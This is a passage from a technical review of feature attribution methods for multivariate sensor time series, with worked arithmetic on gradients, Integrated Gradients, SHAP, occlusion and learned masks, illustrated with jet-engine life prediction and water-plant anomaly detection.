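# Reliability of Feature Attribution on Multivariate Sensor Time Series

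## Sensor-level explanations and the three questions they are asked to answer

Feature attribution techniques explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the model's input a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the task narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. In industry, the inputs are mostly sensor readings (temperatures, pressures, flows, shaft speeds), and the models predict failures or raise alarms. Engineers use attribution to find out which sensors led to a given prediction.

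Aircraft engines are a typical example. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict remaining useful life (RUL), the number of operating cycles an engine has left before it fails. For the three test engines with the least life left, they used Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, to draw heatmaps of sensors against time. The attribution was concentrated on five channels, including s11, a static pressure, and s4, the exhaust temperature. An engineer who sees such a map beside a low RUL may well take it for a diagnosis and plan an inspection around it. Nguyen and colleagues treat the plots as illustrations, not as evidence. Whether anyone should treat them as evidence depends on what claim they are meant to support, and people are often vague about that.

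### Windows, cells and scores

A model of this kind receives a window of the most recent readings, arranged as a matrix with one row per time step and one column per sensor. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model* (Abdullah, 2026) used windows of 30 engine cycles and 17 columns, 14 for sensors and three for operating settings, after dropping seven sensors whose readings never varied. Each window therefore has 510 cells, each holding the value of one column at one time step.

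Let x(t, j) be the reading of sensor j at time step t, and let X be the whole window of readings. The model is a function f that maps X to a number f(X), such as 22 cycles of remaining life. An attribution method takes f and X and returns a matrix the same shape as X, with a score a(t, j) for every cell. The heatmap shows these scores as colours.

A sensor-level explanation has one score per sensor. Analysts usually get it by summing a sensor's scores over all time steps, A(j) = Σ a(t, j), though some sum the absolute values instead. This choice can determine whether a sensor gets a nonzero score. Suppose a model's output is the rise in one temperature across a 30-step window, f(X) = x(30, j) − x(1, j). A gradient method, which scores each cell by how fast the output changes with it, gives +1 to the last cell, −1 to the first and 0 to the 28 in between. The plain sum is 0 even though the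 output depends entirely on this sensor, while the sum of absolute values is 2.

Some heatmaps in maintenance papers cannot provide sensor-level explanations. Abdullah's heatmaps show attention weights, and the network computes only one weight per time step, so an engineer can use them to identify a stretch of time but not a sensor.

### Tasks and data sets

Most models of sensor windows do one of three jobs, two of which are classification and remaining useful life (RUL) regression. In classification, f(X) is the score for one class, such as a type of fault or a stage of wear. In RUL regression, f(X) is the predicted number of cycles left. The training labels are usually capped (at 125 cycles for Nguyen and colleagues and 130 for Abdullah) because a young engine shows hardly any degradation.

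In anomaly detection, by contrast, the number to explain is an error. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes the common scheme for industrial control systems (ICS), the computers that run plants. A model learns from normal operation to predict the next reading of every sensor and actuator. The gap between the predicted and the observed reading is the reconstruction error. Fung and colleagues square this error for each channel, average over all channels, and raise an alarm when the average passes a threshold. The separate errors already rank the channels before anyone applies an attribution method.

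A few data sets recur throughout this literature:

- C-MAPSS is a set of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. According to NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025), its simplest subset, FD001, has 100 engines for training and 100 for testing, one operating condition, and one fault mode, degradation of the high-pressure compressor.
- SWaT (water treatment) and WADI (water distribution) are physical testbeds in Singapore whose operators manipulated sensors and actuators on purpose and recorded which ones.
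- The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant in which researchers can tamper with any sensor or actuator they like.

The division by task is not strict. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, Ramasso and Saxena (2014) reviewed forty publications and found that a significant number had used the CMAPSS run-to-failure data for classification rather than for predicting remaining life.

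### Three questions, one heatmap

Put in front of a heatmap, an engineer may want to know any of the following.

1. Which sensors does this model's output depend on? This is a question about f.
2. Which sensors carry information about the target, for instance about wear? This is a question about the data, and it would have the same answer if nobody had trained a model.
3. Which component is the root cause, meaning the component or reading in the physical system where the fault or attack began? This is a question about the machine.

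A small invented example shows that the three questions can have different answers. A compressor runs hotter as its blades wear. A thermometer in the duct behind it reads D = w + a, where w is the wear (in suitable units) and a is the outside air temperature, which is unrelated to wear. A second thermometer, outside, reads O = a. A vibration sensor reads V = w. An analyst trains a model to estimate wear, and the resulting model is f = D − O. On a day when w = 8 and a = 20, the sensors read 28, 20 and 8, and the model correctly returns 8.

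The model's output depends equally on the two thermometers, with opposite signs, and not at all on vibration. But the sensors that carry information about wear are the duct thermometer and the vibration sensor, since the weather does not wear down blades. The root cause is the blades, which no sensor measures directly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-variable case of the same form to distinguish what a model weights from what is associated with the target. It uses the term "suppressor variable" for an input like the outside thermometer, which is uninformative by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input.

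A second model, g = V, returns the same number as f on every set of readings this machine can produce, so no accuracy test on the machine's own data can distinguish the two. A correct map of g marks only the vibration sensor. The correct maps for f and g have no sensor in common because each describes a different model.

The same situation can arise in engine data. NASA notes that the three operating settings have a substantial effect on engine performance, and Ramasso and Saxena add that operating conditions mask the effects of faults. In the C-MAPSS subsets with six operating conditions, a model may well need the settings to interpret a temperature. The settings would then receive a high attribution, and an engineer would be wrong to conclude that they indicate wear.

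Sensor attributions are even further removed from the root cause. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* (Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, 2008) simulates damage by imposing an exponentially growing loss of flow and efficiency on an engine module and computing the sensor readings with a thermodynamic model. An RUL model does not receive these losses as input. In FD001, the fault is in the high-pressure compressor of every engine, but the channel list in RDocumentation's *train_FD001* places the exhaust temperature sensor, T50 (s4), at the outlet of the low-pressure turbine. Someone who took a high attribution on s4 as the location of the fault would therefore inspect the turbine instead of the compressor.

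An RUL model probably does not contain the information needed for a diagnosis. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, observe that the internal features of such models typically encode remaining life and not the state of any one component. This is to be expected, because training rewards only accurate prediction of the remaining cycles. To get a diagnosis, Henry and colleagues fitted a separate layer to physical measures of component health, then froze it so that later training for RUL could not change it.

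Attributions are easier to mistake for root causes when they explain an anomaly detector, because every channel corresponds to a physical part and an attacked sensor may be among the inputs. Some of the seven operators whom Fung and colleagues surveyed said they would use attributions to choose follow-up tests and consult runbooks. Attributions can mislead them, as one of the SWaT attacks shows. The testbed's operators raised the reported value of AIT504, a chemical sensor, to 16, which shut down a reverse-osmosis sequence. When Fung and colleagues ran a detector on the recording, the error on AIT504 was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and the total error had grown. An accurate explanation of that alarm would have to give much of the weight to sensors that were not attacked.

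Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causal effect among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Some papers guard against this. For example, *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) applies a gradient-based attribution method to SWaT but relies on knowledge of the control logic and the order of events to determine the direction of cause and effect.

### Faithful maps and plausible ones

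Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. It concerns only the first of the three questions. A perfectly faithful map of f = D − O must mark the outside thermometer, because the output depends on its reading.

Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how convincing an explanation is to people. Their argument concerns language models but applies unchanged to sensor models. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They can only judge whether it agrees with their expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users of this system would make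 better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct outputs, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached those outputs.

The same doubt applies to the engine heatmap. Highlighting static pressure looks sensible when an engine's compressor is failing, but it would look just as sensible if the method had ignored the network and coloured each sensor by how strongly it drifts as engines age. Conversely, a model that relied on some quirk of the simulation should produce an odd-looking map, so an engineer who discards odd-looking maps would discard the ones that could reveal the problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) even calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

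Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard for maintenance work too, where the practical choice is between more and less reliable maps.

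### What makes sensor data harder

With a photograph, a viewer can see whether the highlighted pixels cover the dog or the lawn. This check catches gross failures, although it proves nothing about the model, as the previous argument shows. There is no such check for a matrix of 510 scaled readings, because few people could say which part of 30 cycles of static pressure ought to matter.

Sensors on one machine also constrain each other. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) introduced the successor to C-MAPSS, in which one channel is defined as the ratio of fuel flow to static pressure at the compressor outlet. Changing the pressure while holding the ratio and the fuel flow fixed creates an off-data input, a combination of readings that no engine produces. Control loops also create such ties, as in SWaT, where controllers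 adjust the actuators according to sensor readings. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) describes normal process behaviour as repetitive and correlated, which makes anomalies easier to detect but harder to explain. When several sensors carry the same information (redundancy), a model can use any of them. Many attribution methods replace some readings while holding others fixed, so on tightly coupled sensors they test the model on combinations of readings that were absent from its training data.

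A similar problem occurs along the time axis. An engine's temperature at cycle 29 is nearly the same as at cycle 30, so a network can get the same information from either cell, and chance variation in training may determine which one the attribution highlights. Replacing a single cell may barely change the output even when the sensor as a whole matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues therefore blank out three consecutive readings of a sensor at a time.

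Lastly, the signal may not be in any single cell. A slope depends on both early and late readings, and the frequency of a vibration depends on a whole stretch of them. If a model detects a worn bearing by its vibration frequency, the map could highlight the entire vibration channel. It would show the right sensor but not the frequency, which is what a bearing specialist would want to know.

Because inspection settles so little, researchers test attribution methods in other ways. Some prove what a method must return for simple models and fully specified data. Others generate artificial series and plant the signal in chosen cells, or build models whose use of each sensor they control. For ordinary trained networks, whose correct map is unknown, they replace the highest-scored cells and measure how far the output moves, or they scramble the model's weights or training labels and check whether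 the map changes. They also retrain the network to see whether the map stays the same. The water and chemical testbeds have recorded root causes, so they are the most direct test of the root-cause reading. They are a much weaker test of faithfulness, because a map can describe a detector accurately and still miss the root cause if the detector reacted to something else.

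## How saliency, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion score a sensor

Most attribution methods score a cell in one of two ways. Gradient methods compute how fast the output changes as the cell's reading changes slightly. Perturbation methods replace the reading with another value and compare the outputs. The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a very small window. Sensor A reads 1 and then 3, sensor B reads 4 and then 2, and the model is

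f = (A2 − A1) × B2,

where the digits stand for time steps. The output is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4. One can think of A as a temperature and B as a load, so that the model multiplies the rise in temperature by the latest load. The output does not depend on B1 at all.

### Gradients

The simplest score, often called saliency, is the partial derivative of the output with respect to the cell:

a(t, j) = ∂f / ∂x(t, j).

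One backward pass through the network gives this number for every cell. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, trace the method to Simonyan and co-workers, who approximated an image classifier near one picture by a linear function and used the function's coefficients as scores. For a colour picture, they scored each pixel by the largest absolute value among its three channels.

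In the example, the scores for A1, A2, B1 and B2 are −2, 2, 0 and 2. Raising A2 by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.2. Because a gradient is a rate per unit, the same temperature gets a smaller score in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Analysts usually rescale every sensor before training, which makes the score a rate per standard deviation, or per fraction of the sensor's range.

A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the corresponding reading. For a linear model, each product equals that cell's term in the sum. For the example, the products are −2, 6, 0 and 4, which add up to 8, twice the output.

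Gradients can also miss a sensor's contribution where the model's output is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the whole output is due to x. RUL models probably have similar flat regions. If the training labels are capped at 125 cycles, a well-trained model returns about 125 for any healthy engine, and a small change in any one sensor barely changes the output. The saliency map is then close to zero everywhere, whichever sensors the model used to recognise a healthy engine.

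### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline window X′, which stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line from X′ to the actual window X. The score of a cell is

IG(t, j) = (x(t, j) − x′(t, j)) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(X′ + α(X − X′)) / ∂x(t, j) dα,

that is, the distance the cell travels times its average gradient on the way.

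With a baseline of zeros, the window at point α of the path is A = (α, 3α) and B = (4α, 2α). The gradient for A1 is −2α, which averages −1, and A1 increases by 1, so it scores −1. A2 has an average gradient of 1 and increases by 3, so it scores 3. B2 also has an average gradient of 1 and increases by 2, so it scores 2, and B1 scores 0.

The four scores add up to 4, the difference between the actual output and the baseline output, f(X) − f(X′). The scores always sum to this difference, a property called completeness, so they are in the same unit as the model's output. If a model predicts 22 cycles for a worn engine and 120 for the baseline, the scores sum to −98 cycles, and a sensor whose cells total −40 accounts for 40 cycles of that difference.

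Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to approximately the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. In the example, using 20 points, each at the far end of its interval, gives a total of 4.2 instead of 4.

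Other paths from X′ to X also satisfy completeness, but they give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it treats inputs with interchangeable roles alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four new results, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies a particular set of axioms. One set combines completeness, linearity, a condition on symmetric inputs, and a rule that an input the function does not use must score zero. The analyst still has to choose the baseline, because these theorems do not determine which one to use.

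### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces a cell, runs the model again and records the drop in output:

a(t, j) = f(X) − f(X with x(t, j) replaced).

Setting A1 to zero raises the example's output from 4 to 6, so A1 scores −2. A2 scores 6, B1 scores 0 and B2 scores 4. These scores match gradient × input because f is linear in each cell when the others are held fixed. For a network with curved responses, the two methods would give different scores.

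Occlusion can also score a whole sensor at once. Setting both readings of A to zero lowers the output from 4 to 0, so A scores 4, and B scores 4 for the same reason. The scores add up to 8, twice the original output, because the output depends on having both sensors and occlusion assigns the full drop to each. When two sensors duplicate each other, the scores are too low instead. If a model returns the larger of two equal readings, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero.

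Occlusion methods differ in the values they substitute for the original ones. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) distinguishes Feature Occlusion, which uses zeros or random noise, from Augmented Feature Occlusion, which uses the corresponding values from randomly chosen training samples.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, deals with interactions by averaging over every order in which the cells could be added. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the cells in the set S have their actual readings, and let M be the number of cells. The score of cell i is

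φ(i) = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i.

SHAP starts from the baseline window, restores the cells one at a time in some order and credits each with the change it makes to the output. In the order A1, A2, B2, the output stays at 0 until B2 is restored, so B2 gets credit for the full change of 4. In the order B2, A2, A1, restoring B2 changes nothing, A2 adds 6 and A1 subtracts 2. With a zero baseline, averaging over all orders gives scores of −1 for A1, 3 for A2, 0 for B1 and 2 for B2, the same as Integrated Gradients.

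Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree here because f consists of products of two cells, and both methods split such a product evenly between its cells when the baseline is zero. They can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with readings of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value assigns one half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

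Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values. They showed that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output, absent inputs score zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. In SHAP, v(S) is the expected output given the readings in S. The shortcut for estimating it is to draw the absent readings independently of the present ones. This is exact only if the sensors are independent, so it can introduce large errors on a machine whose sensors move together.

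The exact sum is too long for any realistic window, so software approximates it.

- **Shapley sampling** draws random orders and averages the changes, as in the example above.
- **KernelSHAP** runs the model on many partly replaced windows and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which cells were present. The fitted coefficients are the scores. A window with s of M cells present has the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s cells. With four cells, each window that keeps one or three cells has weight 1/4 and each that keeps two has weight 1/8. A regression on all 16 combinations would return exactly −1, 3, 0 and 2. An older method, LIME, fits a similar linear model with weights that its designers chose by intuition, and its scores need not add up to the output.
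- **GradientSHAP** averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. It repeatedly draws a baseline window from a background set and a random point on the path, and multiplies the gradient there by the distance from the baseline.
- **DeepSHAP** extends DeepLIFT, which compares every unit's value on the actual window with its value on a reference window and passes the differences back from the output to the inputs. DeepSHAP computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them by the same rule.

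DeepSHAP is fast because it uses the network's internal structure, but its scores can therefore depend on that structure. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function with different internal structures, and DeepLIFT gave them different scores on the same input. Lundberg and Lee add that DeepLIFT's match with SHAP depends on assuming independent inputs and a linear network.

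### Why attention weights may not name a sensor

Abdullah's attention weights could identify a stretch of time but not a sensor, because each weight applies to a whole time step. In the usual design, earlier layers turn the readings at each time step t into a list of numbers h(t) that mixes all the sensors. The attention layer then computes a positive weight w(t) for each step, with all weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum Σ w(t) h(t). If the weights for the two steps of the example were 0.1 and 0.9, an engineer could tell that the second step dominated the sum, but not whether sensor A or B was responsible.

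Even the time step is uncertain. A recurrent network reads the window step by step and keeps a memory, so h(2) already carries information from step 1. Such a network could compute (A2 − A1) × B2 with all its attention on step 2, because it had already stored A1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in recurrent networks generally, an input can reach the output through the memory as well as through attention, so the attention weights show only part of its influence. Citing earlier work, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) add in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* that attention weights can change substantially without affecting the predictions.

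Designers can give a network a separate set of attention weights for the sensors, which would at least give each sensor a score. The same objections apply to these weights, and because they are never negative, they could not show that a high A1 value lowers the output.

### Two choices that can reorder the sensors

To turn cell scores into a sensor score, the analyst has to choose a baseline and a rule for summing. The table shows the results for the example, using the same model and window in every row.

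| Method and baseline | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Signed sums (A, B) | Absolute sums (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Occlusion by cell, zeros | −2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley, zeros | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, A at its usual 1 and 3, B at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, each sensor at its average over the window | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | 5, −1 | 5, 1 |

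The summing rule can change how sensors rank. With Integrated Gradients and a zero baseline, signed sums tie the sensors at 2 each, while absolute sums put A ahead by 4 to 2. Signed sums preserve completeness, so a sensor's total is still the amount of the output attributed to it, but opposite scores cancel, as they did for the temperature rise in the previous section. Absolute sums avoid this but count noise as importance. A sensor with 30 scores alternating between +0.1 and −0.1 has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 3, so absolute sums could rank it above a sensor with a single score of 2.

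The baseline has an even larger effect. Suppose A always rises from 1 to 3 on this machine, and the analyst uses those readings as A's baseline and zero as B's. A then stays constant along the path, so it scores 0 and B receives all 4. If the analyst instead uses each sensor's average over the window, 2 for A and 3 for B, A scores 5 and B scores −1. B's score is negative because B2 is below its average and a lower load reduces the output.

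These results are all calculated correctly, but each uses a different starting point for comparison. With A at its usual readings, the scores account for the difference between the output and that of a machine with the same temperatures and no load. With the averages, they account for the difference from a machine whose readings were steady.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is near zero and which conveys a complete absence of signal, such as a black image for an image model. The first criterion does not help choose among the three baselines in the table, because the output is exactly 0 for all of them. The second is hard to apply to a running machine, which has no obvious equivalent of a black image, since a reading of zero degrees still indicates a temperature.

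The meaning of a zero baseline also depends on how the analyst scaled the data. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes the two usual procedures. Standardisation gives each sensor a mean of zero, so an all-zero window represents a machine with every sensor at its training average. Min-max scaling maps each sensor's readings to the interval from 0 to 1, so an all-zero window puts every sensor at its lowest recorded value. Two teams that both report a zero baseline could therefore have compared the machine with different states.

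Models do not generally treat zeros as an absence of information. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained ROCKET, a common time-series classifier, on each of 49 two-class data sets and gave each trained model a series of zeros. A model given no information should be undecided between the classes, but in 42 cases the model assigned one class a probability above 0.95.

For regression, Le Nguyen and Ifrim treat an attribution as explaining why the model returned its output instead of a reference value r. They propose that the analyst state r and draw background series from the training data whose outputs are close to it. To explain why the model predicts that an engine has 22 cycles left and not 100, the analyst would use windows from engines with a prediction near 100. For two-class problems, they suggest a background whose average output is near 0.5. One of their candidates is the average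 of the class averages, which keeps the more frequent class from dominating. This seems useful for maintenance data, where faults are rare. The analyst still has to choose among possible backgrounds, because many different windows can have the same output.

GradientSHAP and other methods that use a background set average their attributions over many baselines. In the example, drawing the zero baseline half the time and the window averages the other half would give signed sums of 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B. A different background set would give different sums.

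Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to these assumptions, and that papers should report them along with the heatmap. For sensor-level explanations, this means reporting at least the baseline, the scaling and the summing rule. Without them, an engineer cannot tell whether two rankings differ because the models differ or because the analysts made different choices.

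### Cost and the grouping of cells

The engine windows described earlier have 510 cells, so occlusion needs 510 extra runs of the model for one map. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations however many cells there are, because each computation covers all of them. An exact Shapley calculation would need every subset of the cells, and there are 2^510 subsets, a 154-digit number. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so two runs with different random draws can give different scores.

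Analysts can reduce the computation by treating a group of cells as one unit, so that its cells are either all present or all replaced. Grouping the 510 cells by column leaves 17 units and 131,072 subsets. It also removes the need for a summing rule, since each sensor gets a single score directly.

Computing Shapley values for whole sensors can rank them differently from computing values for each cell and summing them by sensor. Suppose the model were h = A1 × A2 × B2, which equals 6 on the same readings. With a zero baseline, the output is 0 unless all three cells are present, so each cell gets a Shapley value of 2, and the sums are 4 for A and 2 for B. If A and B are the units, the output is 0 unless both are present, so each scores 3. A scores higher in the cell-by-cell calculation only because the model uses two of its cells. For an engineer who wants to know which instrument mattered,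 the whole-sensor calculation seems more relevant.

The published methods differ mainly in what they group.

**TimeSHAP** scores each whole sensor in one calculation and each time step in another. According to Le Nguyen and Ifrim, it also prunes the distant past, assuming that recent readings matter more, and finds important events where high-scoring sensors and time steps intersect.

**WindowSHAP** groups consecutive time steps into segments and applies KernelSHAP to them. One version uses segments of equal length, and another uses a sliding window. A third keeps splitting the series, much as in a binary search, until it meets a stopping condition.

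**TSHAP** is for series from a single sensor. It slides a window along the series and treats the stretch inside as one unit and everything outside as the other. With only two units, the exact Shapley value needs just four outputs:

φ(w) = ½ [f(all) − f(outside only) + f(inside only) − f(neither)].

Each time step then receives the average score of the windows that contain it, divided by the window length. Le Nguyen and Ifrim acknowledge that this spreads credit to irrelevant neighbours. Their second version therefore merges adjacent high-scoring windows into one region and scores that region again. Because each window is a separate two-player calculation, the scores of different windows may not add up to the output.

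**ShaTS** works on multivariate windows and can group their values by time step, by sensor or by process (a set of sensors and actuators in one stage of a plant). Franco de la Peña and colleagues applied it to a detector for the SWaT water-treatment testbed. The detector's windows have 10 time steps and 69 columns, or 690 cells. The columns represent only 44 sensors and actuators because data preparation gave each valve or pump a separate yes-or-no column for each of its states. Grouping these columns by actuator prevents a valve from being marked open and closed at the same time, which could happen if one column's values were replaced alone.

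To remove a group, ShaTS replaces its readings with those from each of a set of background windows (500 in the SWaT study) and averages the outputs. Every sensor's trace comes from a real recording, but the combination of traces may never have occurred. The exact calculation needs 2^(G−1) subsets for each of G groups. This is 32 for SWaT's six processes but almost 9 trillion for 44 devices, so ShaTS also has a sampled version, which samples subsets of every size but assigns more samples to the larger sizes.

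Grouping a sensor's readings into a single score removes information about when they mattered. Temporal Saliency Rescaling keeps that information by scoring the time steps first and then the sensors within the important ones.

### Replacements from a learned generator

All the methods so far also work on tables and images. Crabbé and van der Schaar call them static because they treat each cell as a separate feature and ignore the order of events. If the time steps were shuffled and the model adjusted to match, each cell would keep the same score. Several newer methods use the order, usually to find more realistic replacement values.

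FIT and WinIT draw the replacements from a generative model, a second network trained to generate plausible readings. In Jang and colleagues' summary, FIT scores a reading by how far the model's predicted probabilities shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. WinIT extends this by summing a reading's importance over several time steps, since a valve that opens now may affect the model's output only later.

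Plausible replacements reduce the risk of testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. However, the scores then also depend on the generator, and a badly fitted one can distort them. Both methods compare probability distributions, which suits a fault classifier, but an RUL model that returns a single number would need another way to measure the change in its output.

### Learned masks

Dynamask searches for a set of cells that is enough to reproduce the output. It assigns each cell a mask value m between 0 and 1 and builds a perturbed window from

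m × x(t, j) + (1 − m) × μ(t, j),

where μ is the sensor's average over neighbouring time steps. A cell with m = 1 keeps its reading, and one with m = 0 fades into the average. Crabbé and van der Schaar also offer a version that uses only past readings and one that blurs the series. The method adjusts the mask by gradient descent to keep the output close to the original while pushing a chosen fraction of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The final mask values are the scores, and each new window needs its own search.

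The chosen fraction affects whether the mask selects the right cells. In the example, suppose the mask keeps exactly two cells and replaces the others with their window averages, 2 for A and 3 for B. Keeping A1 and A2 gives an output of 6. Keeping A1 and B1 gives (2 − 1) × 3 = 3, which is closer to the original 4 because the errors in A2 and B2 partly offset each other. The search would therefore select a mask that includes B1, even though B1 has no effect on the output. With three cells, it would correctly select A1, A2 and B2 and reproduce the output exactly. Crabbé and van der Schaar aim for this kind of answer with what they call an extremal mask, the smallest one that reproduces the output to a given precision.

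*Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual replacements for masked readings. Zeros and averages change the shape of a series and can produce inputs unlike real data. Blurred readings stay so close to the originals that the model may still recognise the class, such as a fault, from the masked cells. The paper's method, ContraLSP, trains a network to generate the replacements. It divides the generated windows into two clusters and trains the network to move each window towards the opposite cluster while keeping it within the range of real data. For a faulty machine, the replacement would ideally look like readings from a healthy one.

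ContraLSP also changes the mask. It gives each cell a gate and adds random noise to the gate during training, which pushes the gate to be clearly open or clearly shut. A penalty limits the number of open gates. Another network learns the trend of the series and uses it to smooth the gates over time.

Mask scores have no sign, so they can show that A1 matters but not that it lowers the output. There is also no choice to make between signed and absolute sums. Jang and colleagues consider the missing sign a practical loss, because users typically want to know which readings support the prediction.

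### Trained surrogates

*Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, by Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, introduces TimeX, which avoids feeding altered windows to the original model. TimeX trains two more networks. The first gives each cell a probability, which serves as the cell's score, and draws a mask from these probabilities. The second, the surrogate, learns to work with masked windows. It starts as a copy of the original model's encoder, which turns a window into an internal representation.

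The surrogate is trained to match the original model's behaviour. If the original represents two windows as similar, the surrogate should represent their masked versions as similar too, and the same should hold for the predictions. Another term in the training objective favours connected stretches of time over scattered cells.

Queen and colleagues require masks to be strictly on or off, which prevents a mask from preserving the model's output while ranking the readings wrongly. Suppose a model responds when the first reading in a window is the largest, and the readings are 10 and 4. Mask values of 0.5 and 0.9 shrink them to 5 and 3.6. The first is still the largest, so the model still responds, but the mask ranks the second reading as more important.

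The weak point is that the mask shows which inputs the surrogate depends on, and the surrogate matches the original only in its behaviour on the available data. Like the two models in the compressor example, they could agree on all of that data while using different sensors. Starting the surrogate from the original's weights makes this less likely but does not rule it out. TimeX++, a successor, keeps the trained explainer and adds a network that generates windows meant to stay close to the training data and preserve the predicted label.

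### Path gradients that respect time

TIMING changes the path that Integrated Gradients uses. With a zero baseline, the ordinary path scales all readings by the same factor, which preserves the relations between time steps. Halfway along, sensor A's readings of 1 and 3 become 0.5 and 1.5, so the value still triples. Jang and colleagues argue that ordinary Integrated Gradients therefore never tests what happens when those relations break, and that the scaled windows may be unlike anything in the training data.

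TIMING shrinks only some of the cells and leaves the others at their actual readings. It draws random segments of consecutive time steps, computes Integrated Gradients for the cells in them, and averages each cell's signed score over the draws that included it. Computing a full path for every draw would be slow, so the software uses a different random selection at each point of a single path.

Jang and colleagues' method gives up completeness. They prove that its scores need not add up to the change in output. Suppose the draws in the example are equally likely to shrink A alone, B alone or both. When A shrinks alone, A1 and A2 score −2 and 6. When B shrinks alone, B2 scores 4. When both shrink, A1, A2 and B2 have their earlier scores of −1, 3 and 2. Averaging each cell's scores over the two cases in which its sensor shrinks gives −1.5 for A1, 4.5 for A2 and 3 for B2. These add up to 6, but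 the output is 4. An engineer can therefore use the scores to rank cells but cannot read them as shares of a predicted life in cycles.

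## What mathematics shows about correlated and noise-cancelling sensors

When a machine's sensor readings are correlated, SHAP's definition gives different scores from its usual shortcut, which draws the absent readings independently of the present ones. Researchers disagree about which scores are right. An example with two sensors and a one-term model shows why.

### Two sets of Shapley values for one model

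Suppose two thermometers sit close together on a pipe. The analyst has standardised both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their readings are jointly Gaussian (each follows a bell curve, and the expected reading of one rises linearly with the other), with a correlation of 0.9. The model uses only the first thermometer, f = x1. Both now read 1, so the output is 1, while the average output is 0.

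The calculation requires a value v(S) for each of four sets of sensors. Three are undisputed: 0 for no sensors, 1 for both, and 1 for the first thermometer alone, since the second never affects the output. The disagreement is over the value for the second thermometer alone, where some other value has to replace the first thermometer's reading.

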